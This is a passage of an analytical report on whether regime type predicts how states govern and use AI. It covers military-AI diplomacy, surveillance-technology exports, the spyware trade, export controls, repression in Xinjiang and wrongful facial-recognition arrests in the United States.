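In 2023, most autocracies voted for the UN resolution on autonomous weapons, although 12 of the 13 states that voted against or abstained were autocracies. V-Dem counted roughly 90 autocracies at the time, and only 16 of the 193 UN members took no part in the vote, so more than 50 autocracies must have voted in favour. Someone who guessed that every country would vote yes would have been right about these autocracies and nearly all democracies. In 2026 the resolution again passed easily, with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

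Endorsement of the REAIM documents differs more by regime type. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026) lists 45 endorsing countries. Between 5 and 10 are autocracies, depending on how one rates borderline cases such as Georgia and Kenya. The autocracies include Morocco, Pakistan, Singapore and Türkiye. About 40% to 46% of democracies endorsed the document, compared with 5% to 11% of autocracies. However, 28 of the 45 countries are in Europe, so membership of European institutions and alliances may explain much of the gap. Brazil, New Zealand and South Africa, all democracies, are not on the list.

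Endorsement also demands little of a country. The document sets out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, testing, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026). The great powers' absence is more informative. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that this was the first REAIM document without the support of either China or the United States. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign.

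The sharpest change came in the American vote on a broader resolution on military AI. The United States supported it in 2024 but opposed it in 2025, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. American diplomats said the text could lead to global governance of the technology. That autumn, the United States and other nuclear-armed states also opposed a resolution on keeping nuclear weapons under human control in the age of AI, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). It passed with 115 votes, and Japan abstained.

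If American democracy had weakened by then, as the country's Polity score of 0 suggests, the change in the General Assembly votes would be evidence that regime type matters. This argument works less well for the treaty talks in Geneva, where the United States resisted a binding treaty before its democracy scores declined. In 2024, while Joe Biden was president, Human Rights Watch named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main military powers using the consensus rule to prevent progress.

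By September 2026, more than 70 states had backed a draft text as a basis for negotiating a treaty, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). At the Geneva conference in November, nearly 100 states wanted negotiations on a legally binding ban, The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports, but the United States and Russia opposed them. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel as an opponent, and Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026) names India.

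After talks that ran through the night, the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, as saying that Russia insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions". He expects the states most committed to a treaty to consider negotiating one outside the CCW if the talks stay blocked.

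India, Israel, Russia and the United States all have advanced military technology and enemies they take seriously. Most of the democracies asking for a treaty face less danger or rely on allies for protection. Threats have also led some democracies to abandon limits they used to accept. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Of these five, only Finland endorsed the REAIM document, as did Norway, which also borders Russia. Landmines don't use AI, but they are an older kind of weapon that works without a human decision at the moment of attack. The landmine treaty is the closest thing to a test of whether democracies keep such limits when doing so becomes risky, and these five decided not to.

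### Why both kinds of regime might want machines

Democratic leaders who fear losing elections have a reason to spend money on weapons rather than risk soldiers' lives. Jonathan Caverley develops a version of this argument in *Democratic Militarism* (2014). In his account, the average voter pays little for a high-technology army, because wealthier people pay more of the taxes and machines do more of the fighting. That voter may therefore support wars that would otherwise look too expensive. AI could strengthen this effect by replacing analysts and pilots as well as infantry.

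Survey evidence suggests that voters can accept autonomous weapons that protect their own troops. In a 2016 survey experiment, political scientist Michael Horowitz found that the American public's opposition to autonomous weapons fell when he told people that such weapons would protect American troops or that other countries were developing them. Voters' concern for their own troops also helps to explain why democracies harm foreign civilians more readily than they risk their own soldiers. An air campaign with AI-generated target lists puts few of the attacker's people in danger, which removes one of the main reasons for voters to object.

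Autocrats have other reasons to automate. An army strong enough to defeat an enemy is also strong enough to overthrow the ruler, and Caitlin Talmadge shows in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that rulers who fear coups often promote loyal officers over able ones, limit training and keep tight control of decisions. Machines offer a way around this trade-off because drones can't plot coups or refuse orders to fire on a crowd. Amodei's worry about rulers who no longer need willing soldiers applies the same idea to domestic politics. But an autocrat who replaces officers with software must trust whoever writes and updates it, and a few engineers could be as dangerous as a few colonels. This may make China's Communist Party, which insists that it commands the army, wary of delegating much to machines.

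Armed drones are the best available test, because many countries have bought them and researchers can see who did. In *Droning On*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) collected data on the spread of drones. Countries were more likely to seek them if they faced territorial disputes or terrorism, or had the technical capacity to build them. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to pursue advanced drones, as one would expect if each had its own reason to want them.

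*Who's Prone to Drone?* (Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) tracked the spread of armed drones and found that non-democracies became more likely to acquire them after China entered the export market in about 2011. The United States had restricted its sales, partly under an international agreement on missile technology that China had not joined. Which countries could get armed drones therefore depended on the sellers as well as on what each government wanted, and a study of the earlier years alone would have misjudged the role of regime type.

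These studies provide more evidence about casualties than about distrust of officers. A remotely piloted drone keeps the pilot safe, but it doesn't reduce the number of people a ruler must rely on. The US Air Force needed well over a hundred people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock. Software that selects targets and controls many drones at once would cut that number sharply, so autocrats who distrust their officers should want it much more than they wanted Predators. No dataset yet shows whether they do. The studies also record which countries acquired drones, not which used them carelessly.

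If both mechanisms work, regime type will be a poor guide to which countries adopt AI weapons, but it could still predict how they use them. A democracy that wants to protect its soldiers would probably favour long-range strikes on foreign enemies, while a ruler who distrusts the army would probably want weapons that also work against people at home. The American campaign in Iran fits the democratic pattern. Russian pilots in Kherson don't fit either pattern well, since Russia has accepted enormous losses among its soldiers and the pilots still chose their own victims.

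### How secrecy distorts the comparison

Nearly everything known about Lavender came from Israeli officers who talked to journalists. American officials described the Minab review to Bloomberg, and Shabibi draws on the journalist Katrina Manson's interviews with people who had worked on Maven. Russian and Chinese officers who did the same would risk prison. Because of this severe disclosure bias, the public record of AI mistakes in war consists mostly of Israeli and American ones.

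The wars that get the least outside scrutiny may have the most undetected use of AI. Deen cites a report in which a Sudanese official said a single drone attack in Sudan killed more than 150 people. Nobody has established whether software helped choose the target, and it may never be known.

Autocracies' secrecy is a good reason to distrust comparisons of the number of incidents, but it is not evidence that autocracies commit more of them. Anyone who responds to Minab by saying that China must be hiding something worse is guessing, especially as China has not been at war. Democracies are secretive too. The Pentagon still withholds the Minab findings, the second review of the 2019 strike in Syria and the number of strikes that Maven assisted. Israel's army has not published the data that would settle the argument over Lavender.

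The more reliable evidence comes from people who didn't need permission from the army concerned. UN investigators counted the dead in Minab and documented the attacks in Kherson, and Ukrainian engineers took apart the V2U. Their findings can show who died and what hardware hit them, but rarely what recommendation appeared on the screen, how long an officer looked at it or which limit on civilian deaths applied. Those facts would show how responsibly an army uses AI.

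## Who exports surveillance technology, and to whom

Surveillance exports are better documented publicly than the use of AI in war, because companies often advertise the contracts they win. The seller and the buyer may also live under different regimes, so these sales can help separate the effect of the seller's regime from that of the buyer's.

### Counting the deals

Beraja and colleagues collected data on 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, from 36 countries to 136. The sales cover facial recognition and the "smart city" camera systems that use it.

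The team began with the roughly 1,300 sources in the bibliography of the Carnegie Endowment's index of AI surveillance. A program downloaded each source and picked out the companies, countries and year, and then a research assistant checked whether the source described a real sale. Only 313 did. The team next searched the websites and press coverage of every company in those sources, and checking another 15,351 documents in the same way raised the total to 1,377. The Carnegie researchers had set out to warn about surveillance states, so their list might lean towards notorious companies. The team therefore also searched for sales by the 2,878 surveillance AI companies in Capital IQ, a commercial database of firms.

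The program seems to have missed little of what companies published. When the researchers read all 206 Google documents that it had rejected, they found two real deals. But the method can't find a sale that nobody announced. It also counts a sale to a private company the same as a sale to a police force, because private buyers often work for governments. Prices are available for only about 5% of the deals, so a camera network for a capital city may count the same as a small pilot project.

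The researchers limited their main analysis to the 100 largest economies. Their Polity cutoff of 7 puts countries as different as Saudi Arabia and Israel in one group, "autocracies and weak democracies", so a result for the whole group might come mostly from one type of country.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures differ

On a simple count, mature democracies buy more:

| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies (48) | Autocracies and weak democracies (52) |
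|---|---|---|
| From all sellers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies also have larger economies, about three times as large when comparing averages on a logarithmic scale. A few of them buy far more than the rest, which raises the group's average.

The adjusted figure answers a different question. Beraja and colleagues took every pair of selling and buying countries and recorded whether any sale of surveillance AI had taken place, so ten deals between the same two countries count the same as one. They did the same for 16 categories of other advanced goods, using United Nations trade statistics. Then they fitted an equation:

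trade = β₀ + β₁ × weak + β₂ × AI + β₃ × (weak × AI) + controls

Here "trade" is 1 if a sale took place and 0 if not, "weak" is 1 if the buyer scores below 7 on Polity, and "AI" is 1 if the product is surveillance AI. The controls always include the size of both economies and the distance between them.

Autocracies and weak democracies are 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import advanced goods other than surveillance AI (β₁ = -0.038), but only about half a point less likely to import surveillance AI (β₁ + β₃, where β₃ = 0.033). They are therefore about 3 points more likely to import surveillance AI than their other purchases would predict.

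This reveals a special appetite for surveillance only if the other goods are a fair comparison. They include steam turbines, lasers and radioactive materials, which a poorer country may have little use for under any kind of government. The equation controls for the size of the economy but not for income per person, so some of the 3 points could reflect poverty. The data on the other goods also come from customs records, while the data on surveillance technology come from press announcements. The researchers looked only at whether countries traded, not how much, partly to limit the effect of this difference.

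### Chinese and American customers

China made 250 of the deals and the United States made 215. China sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies, and the United States sold to 57.

China is 22.2 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than one would expect from its sales to mature democracies and its exports of other advanced goods. The standard error is 10.3 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 2 to 43 points, so the difference is probably real but could be small. The same estimate for the United States is -1.5 points, with a standard error of 7.7 and a range of about -17 to +14. American companies may favour either group a little, or neither.

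Because those two ranges overlap, comparing them by eye could mislead. In an appendix, Beraja and colleagues estimated the difference between the two countries directly and got 0.324, with a standard error of 0.103, clearly above zero. Chinese aid doesn't explain the tilt. When they replaced regime type with 167 other characteristics of the buyer, one at a time, few predicted Chinese sales as strongly as regime type did, though a large workforce and high energy production also predicted them.

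American sales leaned towards mature democracies more strongly before any American company in the data had published limits on such sales, which weakens the argument that the American record shows restraint. The American tilt was -0.230 (standard error 0.104) for deals up to 2017 but about zero over the whole period, so many of the new American customers after 2017 must have been autocracies or weak democracies. Three of the 23 American companies had published limits, the first of which dates from 2018. IBM restricted sales by regime type, Microsoft refused to sell to police departments and Google refused to sell to governments. The other 20 companies may have made the later sales to autocracies and weak democracies.

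Chinese companies may also be better at making what such governments want. Chinese police forces are large customers, and their contracts give companies access to government data, such as street camera footage, to train software on. Earlier work by the same researchers found that companies with these contracts became more likely to export.

The American figure is also the one that hidden sales could distort most. Leaving out the United States, as the researchers did in one check, keeps those sales from distorting the comparison between China and other exporters, but it can't reveal what American companies failed to announce. Some do announce deals with autocracies and weak democracies, including one with Kuwait. If American companies disclosed only two in three of these deals, the true average for those countries would be 1.2 deals instead of 0.8, which is still half the average for mature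 democracies. Hidden sales would therefore have to be extensive to reverse the raw figures, but fewer could turn an adjusted tilt of zero into a positive one.

### Buying after unrest

Beraja and colleagues also compared each country with itself over time. They measured yearly political unrest using a database of news reports, and found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years with more unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a purchase that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Purchases did not rise in the years before the unrest, which suggests that governments were reacting to it.

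The pattern also appeared in imports of Chinese weapons, as one would expect if governments were buying tools for repression, but not in mature democracies, in purchases from the United States or in imports of other advanced goods. However, the rough 95% range for the main estimate starts at about zero, and the unrest measure includes reported threats, demands and investigations as well as protests and violence.

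Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought the most surveillance cameras from China during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought the least. The cameras may have helped rulers stay in power, but six transitions are too few to rule out chance. A ruler determined to stay in power might also buy cameras and harass the opposition, without either causing the other.

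### What Huawei's equipment did after it arrived

Knowing who bought a system doesn't tell us how the buyer used it. In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter and Carter studied this question for Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, which is formally private but receives large subsidies from the Chinese state. They used records of 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. Communications equipment, including surveillance systems, made up about 90% of that value.

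The countries that received Huawei projects were poorer and more populous than others and got more Chinese aid, so a direct comparison with countries that received none would be unfair. Carter and Carter instead estimated what would have happened in each recipient without Huawei, using a method called generalized synthetic control:

1. They took countries that never received a Huawei project and estimated the trends in repression that these countries shared, along with the effects of things like protests, coups and economic growth.
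2. For each recipient, they worked out how strongly it had followed each of these trends before its first large transfer. This required at least five years of earlier data.
3. They projected the recipient forward on the same trends, as if the transfer had never happened, and subtracted this prediction from its actual record.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a country's censorship score was 1.0 before the transfer. The method predicts that the score would have reached 1.2 five years later without the transfer, because censorship was rising in similar countries. If the actual score is 1.6, the estimated effect of the transfer is 0.4 rather than the full 0.6 increase.

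Carter and Carter did this separately for autocracies and democracies, using V-Dem's expert ratings of four kinds of digital repression. These are their estimates for transfers of at least $1 million, with standard errors in brackets:

| Kind of repression | Effect in autocracies | Effect in democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.399 (0.093) | 0.077 (0.052) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.433 (0.102) | -0.125 (0.135) |
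| Monitoring of social media | 0.395 (0.165) | 0.203 (0.135) |
| Arrests for political posts | 0.207 (0.077) | -0.180 (0.176) |

The average autocracy scores 0.94 on filtering and the average democracy -1.28, a gap of 2.22. An increase of 0.399 is about 18% of that gap. Carter and Carter put the effects in autocracies at 10% to 25% of the gap between a typical democracy and a typical autocracy, depending on the kind of repression.

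The researchers found no "clear or consistent" effect in democracies, which is weaker than finding that there was none. The contrast between democracies and autocracies is strong for filtering and shutdowns. For monitoring, the estimated effect in democracies is about half as large as in autocracies, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell whether the effects differ. Monitoring is the closest of the four outcomes to surveillance AI, so the evidence that democratic institutions neutralise the equipment is weakest for the outcome most relevant to this report. Filtering also rose slightly in democracies when the researchers included transfers as small as $250,000.

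The ratings could be biased, since an expert who sees Chinese engineers everywhere might assume that repression has increased. To check this, Carter and Carter tested whether Chinese aid or weapons had similar effects on the ratings. They didn't, and neither did the general spread of internet and telephone connections. Huawei's contracts are often secret, so some countries in the comparison group probably had its equipment too, which would make the estimated effects too small.

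Carter and Carter attribute the difference to what buyers want and the checks they face. Uganda's constitution guarantees privacy, but in 2018 its police tracked the opposition politician Bobi Wine with the help of Huawei engineers who shared their office. In Costa Rica, one of the largest recipients of Huawei projects, President Carlos Alvarado quietly set up a unit that gathered confidential personal data. Prosecutors raided his offices in 2020, the legislature held hearings, and he disbanded the unit. The case shows how such checks work, although nobody has suggested that the unit used Huawei equipment.

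Elections alone did not prevent abuse in Zambia, where an elected president's security forces used Huawei technology to intercept journalists' messages and arrest them. Among democracies, Carter and Carter found less digital repression after Huawei transfers where civil society, courts and the press were strong. Where these were weak, governments tended to turn to shutdowns and monitoring.

### The maker and the buyer

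In Carter and Carter's study, the same Chinese company sold to both democracies and autocracies, and repression clearly increased only in the autocracies. This is good evidence that the buyer's institutions matter, but the study can't rule out that the maker's matter too, because it includes no equipment from companies in democracies.

Beraja and colleagues found that, among autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest saw the quality of their elections fall by 0.556 on the researchers' index (standard error 0.209). For American surveillance AI, the fall was 0.671 (standard error 0.360). The American estimate is too imprecise to show that American surveillance AI is as harmful as Chinese, but it gives no evidence that the American technology is safer.

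The two studies seem to disagree about who buys from China, probably because they cover different products. After controlling for population, income and aid, Carter and Carter found that autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive Huawei projects. But Huawei mostly sells cheap telephone and internet networks, which any poor country might want, while Beraja and colleagues count only surveillance AI.

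The regime of the country that makes surveillance AI has some influence on who gets it, but the buyer's regime has more influence on how it is used. The maker can also be involved after the sale, as Huawei's engineers were in Uganda. The spyware industry suggests that companies from democracies would not always refuse that kind of work.

### Spyware from democracies

Spyware is software that secretly takes over a phone, giving whoever runs it access to messages, location, camera and microphone. *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) lists 74 governments that bought commercial spyware or phone-extraction tools between 2011 and 2023, of which 44 were autocracies and 30 were democracies. V-Dem currently counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, so the buyers equal about 48% of autocracies and 34% of democracies.

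There is a gap, but it isn't huge, and buying surveillance technology doesn't necessarily mean abusing it. More than 2,000 American law enforcement agencies have bought phone extraction tools, which police can use only with the phone in hand.

The sellers are mostly in democracies. Of the 74 governments, 56 bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it, with Italy and Germany a distant second and third. *The Global Spyware Market Index*, published by Top10VPN, a commercial website about privacy tools, places 78% of spyware companies in Europe, the United States and Israel. It rates fewer than 10% of their suspected customers as full democracies. How much this counts against democracies depends partly on whether Israel is classified as a democracy, but Italy and Germany are democracies by all the usual measures.

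These figures cover only the commercial market, which governments with skilled hackers of their own don't need. Feldstein and Kot leave out state hacking by China and Russia, as well as by the US National Security Agency and Israel's Unit 8200. The figures therefore can't show that democracies hack more people than autocracies do, but they do show that companies in democracies gave dozens of less capable governments hacking abilities they would have struggled to develop themselves.

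The best-known product is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. In 2021 journalists obtained a list of 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's clients had apparently selected as targets, and identified more than 1,000 of the people on it, including 189 journalists and 85 human rights activists. Investigators also found Pegasus on the phones of people close to Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi journalist whom Saudi agents killed in Istanbul in 2018.

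Governments knew about many of these sales because they had licensed them. Israel and other democracies, including the United States, "tacitly supported these sales by approving export licenses", according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2021). The conditional view would predict this, since most of the targets lived abroad.

Democracies have also used spyware against people in their own countries. In Greece, government operators used a product called Predator against the journalist Thanasis Koukakis and the opposition leader Nikos Androulakis. The Italian government used spyware from the Israeli company Paragon against human rights defenders, according to *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American research institute.

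American investors also play a growing role in the spyware industry. Graham and colleagues found 31 American investors in spyware companies in 2024, up from 11 a year earlier. Israel had 26 and Italy 12, according to The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*. These figures count investors, not the amounts invested. One American firm bought into Paragon, and in early 2025 another invested in Candiru, an Israeli company that the US government had blacklisted in 2021. A group of American investors has since acquired NSO.

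An article in Lawfare, an American publication on security law, welcomes this investment, arguing that it gives the US government more control over the industry. This is reasonable, because American owners have to obey American sanctions and courts. But the control only helps if the government wants to use it.

### American technology in Chinese policing

American companies' sales of surveillance technology to China also complicate the claim that democracies export responsibly. After an investigation, the news agency AP (2025) concluded that American companies "to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state". They sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police forces, government agencies and surveillance companies. IBM's i2 software, which analyses links between people, reached the police in Xinjiang.

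AP reporters interviewed more than 100 people and obtained tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases from a Chinese surveillance company, so the findings don't depend on what American companies chose to disclose. When researchers raised similar concerns earlier, companies replied that they didn't know how customers used their technology or weren't responsible for it.

Data on surveillance AI would include few sales of servers or database programs, because these are not facial recognition deals. A Chinese camera network in Uganda might run on American chips and software, but Beraja and colleagues would record only the Chinese sale. The 215 American deals therefore understate American involvement in surveillance, though nobody has measured by how much. China's 250 deals also understate its involvement if ordinary network equipment like Huawei's is included.

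In a second investigation, the AP found that five American administrations, Republican and Democratic, had allowed or helped such sales while warning about human rights abuses in China. Critics in Congress tried four times to tighten the rules. Technology companies and their trade associations had more than 100 lobbyists working on the issue, and all four attempts failed. In this case democratic institutions served the sellers well, while the people under surveillance had no part in the debate.

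The Chinese government chose to build this system, and American companies were not its only suppliers. Without the American companies, China might have built it more slowly or bought the parts elsewhere. But for about two decades, a democratic government had the means to try to slow it down and mostly didn't use them.

### How export controls have worked

The main American tool against surveillance companies is the Commerce Department's Entity List. American companies need a licence to export to anyone on the list. The department added NSO and Candiru in November 2021 and Intellexa, the group of companies behind Predator, in July 2023.

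Feldstein and Kot say the listing drove NSO to the verge of bankruptcy. Israeli newspapers reported in late 2021 that Israel had cut its list of countries eligible to buy cyber tools from 102 to 37. These measures support the claim that democracies correct themselves after someone exposes a failure, but they had little to do with the victims' ability to vote. The number of American officials among the targets probably did play a part.

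A private lawsuit by WhatsApp also had some effect. In 2025 a US jury ordered NSO to pay $168 million for attacking WhatsApp users through WhatsApp's servers. The judge later cut the sum to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. WhatsApp belongs to Meta and could afford years of litigation, which most victims of spyware can't.

Penalizing individual companies has done much less to stop the trade. Germany's FinFisher closed by March 2022 after police raids and insolvency, and Italy's Hacking Team never recovered from a leak of its files in 2015. Their customers moved to NSO, Candiru and Cytrox. Researchers found that Egyptian operators had hacked the phone of the opposition politician Ayman Nour with NSO's Pegasus and Cytrox's Predator at the same time.

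Companies can also move to where the rules are weakest. Since 2021 European Union law has allowed governments to require a licence for surveillance exports on human rights grounds, but each member state decides on its own licences. NSO set up subsidiaries in Bulgaria and Cyprus, and Intellexa established itself in Cyprus, Greece and Malta. Companies also sell through resellers. Graham and colleagues identified ten in Mexico alone, some of which seem to have used misleading contracts to hide that the product was Pegasus. A follow-up, the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026), calls these intermediaries a gap in current policy.

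Some democracies are still trying to tighten the rules. Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process, whose supporters agreed on a voluntary code of practice for commercial hacking tools in 2025. In *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Brockmann (2026) advises those governments on how to apply their export laws to such tools. It is too early to tell whether the code has stopped any sales.

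The United States has loosened its position. On 30 December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people it had linked to Intellexa, partly reversing the first American sanctions over spyware, as Bloomberg Government's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2025) reports. The Treasury called this a normal response to a petition for reconsideration, according to BTW Media. Intellexa's listing on the Commerce Department's Entity List is a separate measure. NSO has been trying to enter the American market under its new owners. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims* reports that experts see its latest transparency report as part of a campaign to get off the Entity List. The transparency report omits how many customers NSO rejected or cut off over abuses, which earlier editions included.

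Even so, American and European authorities have penalised companies for helping to repress people abroad, though late and inconsistently, while there is no public record of Beijing doing the same to a Chinese company. For example, Huawei signed a $126 million facial recognition contract with Uganda's security forces in 2019, the year after its engineers helped them spy on Bobi Wine.

Most of these limits cover specialised products, but surveillance increasingly runs on general-purpose AI. American controls on AI also apply to particular companies and places, which leaves loopholes. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google legally supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon has accused all three parent companies of links to China's military.

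The US government has also approved the sale of much of the hardware. According to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a House committee said in November 2026 that the government had approved exports of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, some to companies on the Pentagon's list. The same chips can train a chatbot or search camera footage for a face, so outsiders can't tell how many the police will end up using.

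## Facial recognition and other AI in policing at home

Police can use the same camera network to find a missing child or to list everyone who came to a rally, so evidence that a government has the technology does not show that the government uses it to repress people. Regime type barely predicts which governments have AI surveillance, but it is a much better predictor of which of them use digital tools against their critics.

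### Who has the technology

The usual source on ownership is an index that the Carnegie Endowment published in 2019. To build it, Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, searched news reports, company documents and other public sources on 176 countries. He recorded whether each government used facial recognition, "safe city" camera platforms or software that helps police predict and investigate crime. At least 75 did:

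| Kind of country | Share with AI surveillance in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Advanced democracies | 51% |
| Electoral and illiberal democracies | 41% |
| Electoral and competitive autocracies | 41% |
| Closed autocracies | 37% |

Feldstein concluded that regime type is a poor predictor of adoption and that military spending is a better one. Of the 50 countries with the highest military spending, 40 (80%) had the technology, compared with 35 of the other 126 (28%). That is a gap of 52 percentage points, compared with 14 between the top and bottom regime categories.

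This supports the structural view only loosely, because Feldstein ranked countries by total spending, and large, rich countries spend the most in total whether or not anyone threatens them. He thinks big spenders have both more technical capacity and more specific enemies, and a simple ranking can't separate the two.

The index's last update listed 97 countries with AI surveillance. Feldstein (2022), in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, counted 52 of them as democracies. V-Dem listed 89 democracies and 90 autocracies at the time, so about 58% of democracies had the technology, compared with 50% of autocracies.

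Disclosure bias could explain that small lead. If one in four of the autocracies with no recorded system had one, the autocracies' share would rise to 62%. The index also gives a town with one trial project the same weight as a national network, and it does not separate lawful uses from unlawful ones.

### Who uses it to repress

The gap between regimes is far larger for repression, and it is in the opposite direction. In the V-Dem ratings that Carter and Carter used to study Huawei, the average autocracy scores 2.22 points higher than the average democracy on internet filtering, on a scale where one point is roughly one standard deviation.

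As with other measures of how governments treat their own citizens, part of this gap exists by definition. The ratings also cover censorship more than cameras. They are still informative about countries in the middle of the range, which hold real elections but have weak courts. Feldstein (2022) found that 44 of 67 such "swing states" already had AI surveillance. He reports that police in India routinely used facial recognition in sweeps of poor neighbourhoods where many Muslims and migrants live.

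The world average score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, according to Feldstein and Joshi (2026) in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*. It rose in China and Russia, but also in the United States, Argentina and Italy, which used to score low. Feldstein and Joshi consider AI a big factor, but they don't test this against the obvious alternative, that leaders who were weakening democratic institutions anyway also became more repressive online.

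### How the Xinjiang platform picks people

China's western region of Xinjiang, home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples, has the best-documented system for repressing a whole population. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a central database linked to an app on officers' phones. For Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a German security company took a copy of the app apart. It works roughly like this:

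1. Cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones, and officials who visit homes all feed in data. The app asks for details as small as a person's blood type and the colour of their car.
2. The central system compares the data with rules about what is normal. It flags people who use too much electricity, drive a car registered to someone else, or leave their home area without permission. Police also look for 51 suspect internet tools, including WhatsApp.
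3. The system sends an officer to investigate. The officer questions the person or their relatives, may search their phone, and records whether they seem suspicious.
4. Officials decide whom to detain. The app meanwhile scores the officers on how well they complete their tasks.

Much of this is simple "if this, then that" logic. AI helps to recognise faces and number plates, but the rules that turn an ordinary habit into a reason for a police visit could run on a 1990s computer. A more accurate system would not have helped people the government had decided to treat as suspects for using WhatsApp.

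According to leaked police bulletins reported by the ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally arrested another 706, or 67% of the list in total. Some of the rest had died or couldn't be found. The Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication".

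Nearly all the effective objections came from outside China, through leaks, foreign journalists and the American trade restrictions of 2019. That December the regional government announced that everyone in the "training centres" had graduated. By then many Uyghurs had received long prison sentences, so the announcement is weak evidence that the policing changed. Human Rights Watch blames the lack of independent courts, a free press and tolerated civil society groups, which are the checks that the argument for democracies relies on.

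### Unrest and police purchases across China

Xinjiang is an extreme case. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) covers police use of facial recognition across all of China. It combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts, and identifies those awarded to 7,837 facial recognition companies.

Police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid growth, could have caused both, so the researchers looked only at the unrest that local weather helped to predict. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets, but it gives police no separate reason to change what they buy. This method gave a larger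 effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

It was harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where trouble is likely. The researchers compared how strongly weather that favours unrest affected different prefectures. Such weather had about a quarter less effect where police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition. If the weather would normally cause eight incidents, it would cause six in a prefecture with the extra technology. The rough 95% range for the reduction runs from almost zero to about half.

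Other checks make it more plausible that the technology itself mattered. Facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras cut the effect of the weather by more than half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks. After police bought facial recognition, they hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is some of the most direct evidence for Amodei's claim that AI lets rulers control a population with fewer enforcers.

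Beraja and colleagues don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Nobody has run the same test on police forces in democracies, so it is unclear how much of what their study found in China is due to autocracy.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that prediction will ever give autocrats precise control. As an invented example, suppose a city of 10 million has 1,000 people who would organise a protest, and software flags 90% of them along with 1% of everyone else. The police get 900 organisers and about 100,000 other people. With a stricter threshold that flags half the organisers and 0.1% of everyone else, they get 500 organisers and about 10,000 other people, but miss the other 500 organisers. Rulers can choose which error to make, but they can't avoid both. In Xinjiang, the authorities chose to detain very large numbers of harmless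 people, which would be much harder for a government that has to face courts and voters.

### American police and immigration agents

American detectives typically run a picture from a security camera through a database of police or driving licence photos, and the software returns a list of similar faces. No federal law governs this. About 15 states had set limits by the end of 2024, and police guidelines usually describe a match as a lead that needs other evidence.

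Police often arrest people identified by facial recognition software without first finding independent evidence against them. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that 15 police departments had done this, and it counted at least eight wrongful arrests. More have followed. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. That July, officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps over a bank fraud in North Dakota, and she spent more than five months in jail before bank records showed that she had been at home.

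The real number of cases is probably higher than the known number, since police often don't tell defendants that they used the software. No national count of searches exists, so nobody can calculate an error rate. Most of the people in the known cases are Black.

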